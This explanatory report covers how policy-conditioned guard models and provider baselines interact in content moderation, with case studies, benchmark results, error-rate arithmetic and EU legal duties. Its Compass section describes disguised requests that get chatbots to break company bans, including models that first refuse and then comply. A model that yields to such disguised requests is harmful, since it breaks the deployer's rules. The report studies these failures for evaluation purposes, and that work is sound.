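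A third option is to state an order of authority in writing. OpenAI does this for its assistants in the model spec, which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues stress-tested. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules. Developers' and users' instructions rank below those rules, followed by defaults that apply when nobody has asked for anything else. For example, a hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user who asks the assistant to mock them overrides a default against abuse.

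For the forum, this could work better than a separate classifier. If the provider treats its ban on dosage advice as a default, the forum can lift it with an explicit instruction. A system that blocks whatever either model flags can't make that exception. But one model has to read all the instructions and rank them correctly, and models often misapply exceptions in long policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the spec. Training can lag behind the spec or teach unintended behavior, and it can't cover every situation.

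Finally, a provider can train limits into the model's weights, so that the model flags certain content whatever the customer's policy permits, and even if the customer deletes every written rule. But nobody can read these limits, and the provider may not know exactly where they end. From outside, a deliberate limit looks the same as an accidental content prior. For example, when QwenGuard flagged images under a policy that permitted everything, the result did not show how much of the model's strictness the developers intended. Trained limits may also explain why some models refused to classify a few of the SafePyramid conversations.

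### What customers can change

Providers' documents usually separate settings a customer can adjust from limits it can't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The 2026 explanation adds that some defaults are easier to change than others. An assistant can pick up a preference about tone from context, but it should give up its default of objectivity only if somebody explicitly asks. OpenAI says most of its hard rules are prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. Extra safeguards apply to users under 18.

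The spec covers how models behave, while OpenAI's usage policies cover what customers do with them. Under those policies, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, nobody may use the company's services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and no developer is exempt. OpenAI can enforce this rule by restricting access as well as by using a classifier. It advises developers to attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each user, partly so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation.

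Microsoft's Azure cloud service gives customers adjustable filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A filter set to "low" flags content of low severity and above, and one set to "high" flags only the most severe content. Every customer can change these thresholds, but Microsoft lets only approved customers turn a filter off. According to its instructions for configuring the filters, only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and it is not currently possible to become one.

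The settings are also easy to misunderstand. Microsoft's documentation labels "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, which appears to be backwards, since a filter set to "low" flags more. A customer who trusted the labels could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it. An agent's own filters also completely replace those on the model it uses, even where the agent's are looser, so the model's filters don't act as a minimum for every agent.

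A severity threshold is a poor tool for some legitimate uses. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a transcription service for doctors that was expanding to psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure's self-harm filter kept blocking their notes, including phrases such as "no self-injury intentions" and "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", which psychiatric records have to include. Müller had already relaxed the filters as far as Azure allowed and had asked for an exemption.

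A Microsoft moderator replied that the filters are deliberately conservative about self-harm and can't reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Microsoft doesn't remove this protection from general-purpose services, but the moderator said it can make narrow exceptions for controlled clinical settings. Applicants must show, among other things, that they verify clinicians' identities, log access to records and have signed a contract required by American health privacy law, though Müller's service ran in Switzerland.

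In the meantime, the moderator suggested that a clinician review each transcript and send the model only redacted or approved sections. Approval alone wouldn't help much, since the filter would still process the same words, and redaction would remove words that need to be in the record. The moderator also suggested labelling each note as psychiatric, but warned that this might not work.

This is one developer's account, and the thread doesn't show whether Microsoft granted the exemption. But the problem is plausible, and it could affect moderation too. If a forum sends posts about suicide to a model on Azure for classification, the platform's filter may block a post before the model can apply the forum's policy. The forum's operators would need to check whether the platform screens the guard model's input.

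### Child sexual abuse images

Hardly anyone thinks customers should be free to permit images of child sexual abuse, so this is a natural category for providers to keep fixed. OpenAI announced a new classifier for these images in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. Platforms already find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of catalogued ones. The new classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, and it has a separate signal for images that AI may have generated.

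The classifier's taxonomy appears to be fixed. OpenAI defines the categories in the model's documentation, and customers don't seem to be able to supply their own definitions. Customers do decide what score triggers a review and who carries it out.

OpenAI also controls who can use the classifier. It is free, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must apply and have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. ROOST's free software, Coop, does both. Customers of OpenAI's general moderation model can use its scores to enforce any policy they like, but OpenAI tells them never to send the model suspected abuse images.

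A fixed definition of child sexual abuse images has a practical advantage as well as a moral one. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary company can't collect a few hundred of them to test an edited rule. OpenAI itself relied on NCMEC for controlled access to data from past cases. If customers could edit the definition, a badly worded exception might go unnoticed for a long time.

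Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. At fal, one of the first companies to test the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. That figure excludes less confident flags, which are probably wrong more often.

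But fixing a definition doesn't ensure that a model applies it equally well to everyone. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, in the test data, the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children, 38.7%, was therefore about two and a half times the next highest, 15.5%. Detection was also weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

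Customers couldn't close that gap by rewriting a policy, because the wording doesn't cause it. A platform could lower its threshold and hire more reviewers, which would catch more abuse but also flag more innocent photographs. Otherwise it has to wait for OpenAI to improve the model. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since other developers of such classifiers don't. Nobody can tell whether those other classifiers do better, but the researchers expect similar disparities elsewhere.

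### Company bans that chatbots fail to enforce

In the psychiatric case, the baseline blocked something the customer allowed. The opposite conflict arises when a company bans something most people consider harmless, such as talking about a competitor's cars. No baseline prevents the company from adding this rule, but the model may not enforce it.

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for eight invented organisations, including a carmaker, a bank and a healthcare company. Each chatbot's instructions listed what it may do and what it must not do. AI models generated 5,920 requests of four kinds. Some were plainly allowed, some were plainly banned, and some were allowed but resembled a banned request. For example, a user whose colleague has collapsed with chest pain asks the healthcare chatbot for the emergency unit's phone number, which resembles a request for a diagnosis.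 The rest were banned requests disguised as, for instance, hypothetical scenarios or questions about regulations.

The table covers some of the chatbots and gives the percentage of requests each handled correctly. The last two rows show results with an added filter, described below the table.

| Chatbot | Plainly allowed | Allowed lookalike | Plainly banned | Banned, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
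| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 with filter | 94.7 | 37.2 | 96.7 | 54.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with filter | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |

Across all seven models in the main results, chatbots handled more than 97% of plainly allowed requests correctly but only 13% to 40% of plainly banned ones. The paper's abstract gives 13% to 40% as the range for adversarial requests, which makes the results sound better than they are, because the range for disguised requests was 3% to 20%.

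The scoring is strict, which may account for some of the failures. When a request is banned, a chatbot passes only if it declines to answer substantively and breaks no rules. If a customer asks the carmaker's chatbot to compare a car with a rival's, and the chatbot describes only its own company's car, it has arguably followed the rule but could still fail. Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all these models are now old.

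Strict scoring doesn't explain all the failures, though. The researchers found that when the open models failed on the disguised requests, they had usually just complied. In 61% to 65% of the proprietary models' failures, the chatbot first refused and then supplied the banned information. The researchers suggest that safety training conflicts with the pressure to be helpful in these models. Another possible cause is that general training does little to teach a chatbot to treat a carmaker's sales figures or a comparison of two cars as dangerous.

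Telling the chatbots more firmly to refuse made almost no difference. Eight worked examples helped somewhat more, raising Claude's score on disguised requests from 20.5% to 33.9%, but they lowered its score on allowed lookalikes from 92.8% to 87.2%.

The filter, a small model called GPT-4.1 Nano, had a much larger effect. It received the same company policy, labelled each request "allow" or "deny", and blocked the denied ones before they reached the chatbot. This made it a policy-conditioned guard model, though it had no special training for the job. It stopped nearly all the plainly banned requests. According to the paper's text, it did as well on disguised ones, but the published scores for those are only 54% to 61%.

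The filter also blocked most of the allowed lookalikes. GPT-5 is useful for estimating the filter's behaviour because, without the filter, it answered nearly all the lookalikes properly and refused almost none of the disguised violations. Adding the filter lowered GPT-5's score on lookalikes by 59 points and raised its score on disguised violations by 51, so the filter blocked a larger share of the legitimate requests than of the prohibited ones they resembled. It seems to have reacted to a request's subject and wording, and hardly at all to what the user was asking for, so a healthcare company that installed it would turn away the person asking for the emergency unit's number.

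Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the labels in samples of the harder requests, so mislabelling can explain only a small part of this. A specialised guard model might do considerably better than GPT-4.1 Nano. The filter read only the request, so also checking the chatbot's reply could catch replies that begin with a refusal and then answer the question.

Training can help the chatbots themselves enforce company bans. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven of the eight organisations and tested them on the last, a telecom company. Correct handling of disguised requests rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%, with little loss of performance on allowed requests. Since the models hadn't been trained on the telecom company's rules, they had learned something about enforcing company bans in general, although the same team wrote all eight policies.

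Controllable safety alignment, a 2024 method, lets a deployer adjust an assistant's limits while the model runs, using a configuration for its setting. It changes the assistant's own behavior rather than placing a filter in front of it. Results from *Compass* suggest that leading assistants in 2025 still needed more than a written list of bans to behave as a company wanted.

### Firm limits and hidden limits

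The main argument for a firm baseline is that it protects people who have no say in the customer's policy. A child in an abuse image, or someone whose address a stranger posts with a threat, never agreed to the platform's rules and can't move to a stricter platform. If every customer can remove every limit, these people's protection depends on the least careful customer. A customer may also have a financial reason to permit the harm, and the provider is sometimes the only other party that can stop it.

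The argument for baseline limits is weaker when the people at risk are the users themselves. Members of the harm-reduction forum can judge better than a model provider whether dosage warnings help them, and removing the warnings could make them less safe. The argument is also weaker for a psychiatrist's notes, because blocking them protects nobody. The limits could similarly obstruct lawyers preparing evidence of threats and researchers studying extremist posts. A wrong limit in a shared baseline also affects more customers than a mistake in one forum's policy, because it applies to all of them.

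Whether a customer's rules conflict with a baseline limit depends largely on how narrowly the provider draws it. A forum for advice about taking drugs loses nothing under a baseline that bans selling them, but it can't serve its purpose under one that bans all such advice. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could restrict intellectual freedom only when it considers them necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. That standard is sensible, though OpenAI also decides when its own rules meet it.

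A provider can keep a limit firm and still tell customers about it. If the system returned "blocked by the provider's self-harm limit" instead of a general error, the forum would know not to spend a week rewording its policy. But a detailed description can help people evade the limit. For example, publishing which abuse images a classifier tends to miss might help an offender. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that hiding such weaknesses doesn't remove them and leaves platforms unable to set thresholds or plan reviews. Their argument is the stronger one for disclosing a classifier's error rates and the existence of a limit, but it's less clear that providers should publish the exact wording that gets past a filter.

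An exemption process can allow legitimate exceptions to a firm limit because it relies on facts about the customer that aren't available to a classifier. For example, Azure's filter can't determine whether a note's author is a psychiatrist, but a transcription company can verify its users and let Microsoft audit how it does so. This works only if the provider publishes its criteria and decides within a reasonable time. A small volunteer-run forum may struggle to produce the paperwork even if its purpose is sound.

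A deployer can test for hidden limits before committing to a provider. It could collect 50 legitimate posts that a cautious company might want to block, write a policy that explicitly permits them, and run them through the provider's complete system. If the system blocks some, running the same posts through a downloadable guard model with no platform filter would help show whether the policy is at fault. The deployer could then ask the provider about any posts that only its platform blocked.

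## What systems in use show

A guard model in use faces conditions that tests rarely reproduce. Most live content is harmless, and users react to what the model blocks. Nearly everything the public knows about such systems comes from talks, blog posts and statements to journalists by the companies that run them. Outsiders can't check the figures because they don't have the data.

### DoorDash's chat moderation

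Customers and couriers of DoorDash, an American delivery company, exchange more than four million chat messages a day. Pereira (2025) described the company's moderation system in *SafeChat*, a post on its engineering blog, and added more detail in a 2026 talk of the same name.

In the first version of DoorDash's system, every message went to a free moderation service, which cleared about 90% of them. A fast language model then cleared most of the rest, leaving 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise model. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million examples from this system to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two stages.

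Pereira advises against simply asking a language model whether a message is safe, because people disagree about what "safe" means. Scores also let DoorDash match its response to a message's severity. DoorDash censors swearing, blocks insults, and lets someone who receives a threat cancel the order for free. In the worst cases, the company itself cancels the order.

Other DoorDash teams wanted the same approach for profile pictures, reviews and fraud, so the company turned it into a general platform. Each team can write its own prompt and test it on past content before the prompt goes live, with people marking the results right or wrong. These prompts are much like customer policies, but neither account reports how closely the models follow them.

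Pereira reports that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly half. The blog post gives the 50% figure for incidents of low and medium severity. The figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and neither account mentions a control group, so other changes during the same period may have contributed. The drop is large enough that the system probably helped. But incidents would also fall if the system blocked many harmless messages, and Pereira doesn't say how many it blocks.

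The number of harmless messages the system blocks could be large compared with the number of incidents it prevents. DoorDash (2024) said that more than 99.99% of deliveries had no safety incident, or fewer than 100 incidents per million deliveries. Halving that rate would prevent fewer than 50 incidents per million deliveries. If the system wrongly blocked 0.1% of messages, it would stop about 4,000 harmless ones a day.

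Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the talk, Pereira says a "small single-digit percent" of messages were unsafe, which would be at least 40,000 a day. According to the blog post, the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, so only about 8,000 a day reach the language model. Either the classifier misses most unsafe messages, or the first estimate includes many that DoorDash wouldn't act on. The second seems more likely, because the estimate came from an off-the-shelf moderation service.

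DoorDash's classifier cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so the language model never checked them. DoorDash learned of the problem from complaints and retrained the classifier.

### Accounts from other companies

By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. We can't calculate the models' error rate from the first figure without knowing the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, for instance, the models would be wrong 8.7% of the time.

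Some well-known failures had little to do with how a model interpreted a policy. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, then said its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles in bursts.

An automated system at Discord, a chat platform, flagged harmless images such as chessboards and spreadsheets. A bug then turned temporary upload restrictions into account bans, and the platform wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts, according to the AI Incident Database's *Discord users*. A more accurate image model would have reduced the bans but not fixed the bug.

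Evidence about guard models that deployers can download is thinner. Zentropi says some of the world's largest websites use CoPE in production, but its announcement doesn't name them or give their error rates. ROOST, whose model community brings together developers and users of open safety models, helped to run a hackathon in December 2025. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports that 75 participants worked on projects such as comparing versions of a policy, testing policies in languages other than English, and helping staff review appeals. These projects were prototypes, so they show what people want to do with the models but not how well the models work on a live platform.

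### Base rates

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, and 0.5% of them break its policy. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,950 of the 995,000 legitimate posts. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore only 31%.

On a benchmark where half the posts are violations, the same classifier would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 94%. Its F1 on the platform is only 46% because legitimate posts outnumber violations there by 199 to 1, even though its recall and false positive rate are the same. If *p* is the share of posts that are violations, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, precision is *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

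To reach 90% precision on the platform with the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. A benchmark with 500 legitimate posts can't measure a rate that low, because even a classifier with twice that rate would usually flag none of them.

At a 1% false positive rate, someone who writes 100 legitimate posts will have one flagged on average, but the mistakes won't be spread evenly among users. A member of the harm-reduction forum who mostly posts dosage warnings could lose nearly all of them, while someone who posts about football loses none.

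These numbers also show why DoorDash's design makes sense. Suppose a second model reviews the 14,450 flags, keeping 90% of the correct ones and dismissing 95% of the wrong ones. That leaves 4,050 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so precision rises to 89%, but overall recall falls to 81%.

### Error rates in transparency reports

Large platforms in the EU have to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. These were the first reports to use a common template. The table shows some of the platforms' own figures, in percent.

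| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 |

YouTube's accuracy on users' content is almost 99% even though its recall is close to zero. If these figures describe the same content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and a system that never flagged anything would have been equally accurate.

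TikTok's high recall may also overstate how much violating content its systems catch. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the same period and that its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review. That matches its recall, which suggests that TikTok calculates recall by dividing automated removals by all removals. If so, violations that nobody found don't count as misses. Even with 97.6% precision, TikTok would have made about 2.5 million wrong automated removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

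Snapchat reports 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all come from one set of decisions, because accuracy would have to be at least about 89% with that precision and recall. Averaging across countries might explain the discrepancy.

Trujillo and colleagues found other inconsistencies. For example, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labeled none of their individual decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. The reported figures also cover each platform's automated moderation as a whole, so they don't measure how well any model follows a written policy.

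### Successful appeals

Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions are wrong.

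Successful appeals can show the minimum number of mistakes a platform has made. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If the reversals are genuine corrections, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than correcting a mistake.

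A moderation decision can be reversed on appeal because the policy changed. If a forum lifts its ban on dosage warnings while an appeal is pending, restoring a post removed under that ban doesn't show that the guard model misapplied the old rule. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count a reversal only if the second review used the same evidence and policy version. They also warn that a platform can make its record look better by granting fewer appeals.

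Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it checks whether each decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned 52% of nearly 600 removals and 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up. It overturned 65 out of 100 removals made under rules on restricted goods and services.

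These disputes are a small, self-selected group, and people as well as software may have made the decisions under review. The rates above exclude the 72% of the centre's decisions in which it never received the content and ruled for the user by default.

### After a policy edit

An edit to a policy can change the number of flags far more than its author expects. Suppose a new clause raises the false positive rate in the million-post example from 1% to 1.5%. On a benchmark with 500 legitimate posts, that adds two or three wrong flags. On the platform, it adds 4,975 and raises the total number of flags by about a third, so moderators who could just keep up before will fall behind.

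*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, using policies with different amounts of detail. With more detailed policies, the models flagged fewer posts and their decisions were closer to human judgements. Adding detail to a policy can therefore change what gets flagged, even if the author only wants to explain an existing rule.

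An edit can also make an old threshold unsuitable. Suppose the harm-reduction forum deletes posts that score above 0.7, and dosage warnings usually score 0.9. The forum adds an exception for warnings, and their scores fall to 0.75, but the forum still deletes them because they remain above the threshold. To choose a new threshold, the forum would have to label a sample of posts under the edited policy and compare the labels with the new scores.

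In a staged system, editing the policy only affects the models that read it. DoorDash found that most complaints reaching its staff were about disrespect, so it added a disrespect score to the language model's task. But the small classifier, which screens messages first, may still clear many disrespectful ones unless DoorDash retrains it too.

Changing a policy also makes earlier decisions inconsistent with it. If the forum starts allowing dosage warnings in April, it can restore those it removed in March, provided it kept copies. A stricter rule is harder to apply to old posts, because deleting them would penalise members for something the rules allowed at the time, but leaving them up may mislead new members about what they can post.

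Some inconsistencies will be accidental, since rewording alone can change verdicts. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing decided cases and judging each new post by a vote among the most similar ones. When the policy changes, the deployer relabels the affected cases. This should keep unrelated decisions stable, but someone has to find all the affected cases.

### Checking an edit before and after release

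The easiest way to check an edited policy is to run it on stored posts. DoorDash's teams use about 1,000 past cases, because Pereira found that people became careless when asked to label more. If 0.5% of posts violate the policy, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five violations, too few to estimate recall. Even if the model flagged none of the other posts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 wrong flags per million posts.

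A deployer can learn more from a replay by running the old and new policies on a much larger set of posts and reading only those whose verdicts changed. This reveals unwanted side effects but misses posts whose verdicts should have changed and didn't, so the deployer also has to look for posts the edit was meant to affect. Treating past moderation decisions as correct answers is risky. In the Bluesky study, human annotators judged as safe several posts that the platform had moderated.

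*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a project that tracks models' refusals over time and detects providers' unannounced policy changes.

Tests on stored posts can't predict how people will write once the rule changes, and the posts may not reflect current slang or events. Shadow running solves the second problem by applying the new system to live content without acting on its decisions. DoorDash ran an image model this way for two weeks while people checked the flagged images and a sample of the others. They found so many false positives that DoorDash chose a different model. When DoorDash introduced voice moderation, people again reviewed the flagged calls before it allowed any automatic action.

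But users don't appeal or try to evade verdicts that have no effect, and a two-week trial can miss an election or a festival. Shadow running also doesn't test the software that carries out penalties, so it probably wouldn't have caught Discord's bug.

After release, people can review a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Finding missed violations this way takes a lot of work. In the million-post example, 500 violations remain among 985,550 unflagged posts, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 2,000 posts on average to find one.

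Language models can do some of this labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that must pass a test against expert labels before launch. Further tests are used to detect changes in the policy, the content or the model. The system's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human agents'. But the labeling model may misinterpret the policy in the same ways as the guard model. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar concern about human auditors who share the platform's rulebook and training.

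A platform can also release an edit gradually, perhaps to 1% of users at first. In the million-post example, that would cover about 10,000 posts and produce around 145 flags, enough for the platform to notice a sudden surge. But a problem that affects one post in 10,000 would probably appear once or not at all. Appeals may also arrive too late to help, since EU users have six months to complain.

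When a platform releases a policy edit gradually, two people can post the same thing and get different verdicts, which is hard to justify to the person whose post is removed. But if the platform assigns users at random, those still under the old policy form a control group, so the platform can estimate the edit's effect more reliably than DoorDash could with its before-and-after comparison.

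## Who is responsible when an edited policy fails

Suppose the harm-reduction forum bans offers to sell drugs but makes an exception for "warnings about the strength or contents of a drug". A moderator notices that the exception doesn't cover recommendations of testing services. On Monday, the moderator rewrites it to allow "posts that help people avoid dangerous drugs". On Wednesday, the provider updates the guard model. By the weekend, dealers are posting messages like "Lab-tested pills, much safer than what's going round, message me", and the guard model lets them through. A member buys some of the pills and ends up in hospital.

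The moderator may blame the model, while the provider may blame the policy's wording. The forum can learn a lot about who is right by rerunning old posts through the system.

### Finding the cause by replay

The forum collects 200 stored posts that offer drugs for sale and mention safety. It runs them through the old and new models under the old and new policies. The table shows hypothetical counts of blocked posts.

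| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 188 | 171 |
| New model | 186 | 92 |

Changing only the policy lets through 17 more posts, changing only the model lets through two more, and changing both lets through 96 more. If the two effects added up, the system would still block 169 posts, so most of the failure comes from how the new model handles the new text. The forum would have missed the problem if it had tested the edit only on Monday, and so would the provider if it had tested the update only on the old policy.

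The forum could divide the 96 posts by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders. The edit accounts for 17 posts with the old model and 94 with the new one, an average of 55.5. The update accounts for two under the old policy and 79 under the new one, an average of 40.5. These averages, called Shapley values in game theory, always add up to the total. They measure each change's contribution to the result, which isn't the same as blame.

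Some models give different answers when run repeatedly on the same input, so the forum should run each combination several times. It should also check that the old model with the old policy reproduces the verdicts in its logs. If it doesn't, the logs are probably missing something, and the other comparisons are less reliable.

A replay shows which change altered the verdicts, but not what the new text means. To find that out, the forum could ask five people to apply the new policy to the posts, mixed with harmless ones. If they agree that it allows the sales, the model followed the text and the drafting was at fault. If they agree that it forbids them, the model misapplied it. Here they might well disagree, because the ban on sales conflicts with the new exception and the policy sets no priority between them, which is mainly a drafting fault.

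The forum shouldn't tell the panel what went wrong, since people who know that sales got through may be more likely to conclude that the text banned them. It should also establish separately what the moderator intended. A note written before the edit is better evidence of that than what the moderator remembers after someone has been hurt.

| Fault | Evidence for it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
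| Drafting | Readers agree that the text allows the posts, or can't agree | Both policies, the reason for the edit, the panel's labels |
| Reading | Readers agree that the text forbids the posts, but the model passes them | Model version, full input and output, the panel's labels |
| Threshold | The model scores the posts as likely violations, but below the cut-off | Scores, past cut-offs, the data used to choose them |
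| Integration | A replay blocks posts that the live system passed | The policy actually loaded, errors and time-outs, the action taken |
| Approval | A reasonable test before release would have exposed the problem | Test results, the approver's name, the reasons for going ahead |

An approval fault usually occurs alongside another fault. For example, the moderator might have drafted the exception badly, and a colleague might have approved it without testing it on any sales posts.

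Keeping old policies takes almost no storage. A 3,000-word policy is about 20 kilobytes, so ten years of weekly edits would fit in about 10 megabytes. Old posts are riskier to keep because they can reveal a member's health or drug use. The forum could keep disputed posts and a small random sample, limit who can read them, and set a date for deletion.

The old model can be harder to keep than the old policy text. If the forum uses a hosted model and the provider retires the previous version, nobody outside the provider can fill in the first row of the replay table. A forum that runs a downloaded model can save a copy. The forum should also save the exact input the model received, because some systems shorten a long policy before the model receives it.

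### Duties under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) places a platform's duties on the forum, whichever company supplies its guard model. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, a platform isn't liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about the post, or if it acts quickly once it does. The missed sales therefore don't by themselves make the forum liable, and using a guard model voluntarily doesn't remove this protection. But the forum can gain the relevant knowledge from a sufficiently clear user complaint and, presumably, from the replay. If a moderator finds drug offers still online during the investigation, the forum should remove them at once.

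A policy edit can also create a duty to inform users. The forum has to explain its restrictions in clear and unambiguous language, describe its moderation tools, and announce significant changes to its terms. It may give the guard model a longer version of its rules than members see, but the two versions have to agree.

If the forum removes a post, it must tell the author which of its terms the post broke and, where relevant, that it used automated means. It can't do this properly if the guard model relied on a clause that appears only in the internal version. A score alone doesn't help much either, because it doesn't identify a rule.

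When users appeal, the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions, so a platform can't just rerun its guard model on the post and send the result. The Council of the European Union text exempts micro and small enterprises from the rules on appeals, but not from the duties to publish clear terms and give reasons. The exemption would cover many specialist forums, since EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

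### When an edit makes a deployer the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer can become the provider of a system it has changed, but only if the system is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

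High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify these systems in May 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). Ordinary forum moderation isn't a listed use, so rewriting the exception wouldn't make the forum the guard model's provider under this Act.

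With a policy-conditioned model, though, a customer could become the provider under the AI Act just by writing a different policy. Suppose a company gives a general-purpose guard model the rule "flag applicants with less than five years' experience" and uses it to reject job applications. The model is the same, but filtering job applicants is a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose system. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose, even though it didn't change the underlying model.

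An edit to a system that is already high-risk counts as a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr suggests that official guidance could list the kinds of changes that may affect compliance, including reconfigured filters, replacement guardrails and new safety thresholds. In one of the paper's harder cases, a personnel department lowers a cut-off using the vendor's own settings, which may change the risk even though the code stays the same.

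A provider can reduce this uncertainty by assessing a wide range of edits in advance, which shifts some of the testing from its customers to itself. If it assesses only one policy, customers have to work out whether each edit needs a new assessment.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where an update to one system changes the risk scores that another system uses, so the second may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, when a small classifier screens posts for a guard model, an update to the classifier can change which posts reach the guard model, so investigators need records from both.

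In July 2026, the EU amended the rules on what the original provider must give a new provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk, this now explicitly includes information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. For a guard model, that information could include how often it misses exceptions in long policies. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its documentation might be enough to do that.

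None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the first three sections of the high-risk chapter, which include Article 25, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028.

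### The new product liability rules

The member in hospital is more likely to benefit from the EU's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It is due to apply from 9 December 2026 through member states' national laws. Injured people will have to prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage, not that its manufacturer was careless.

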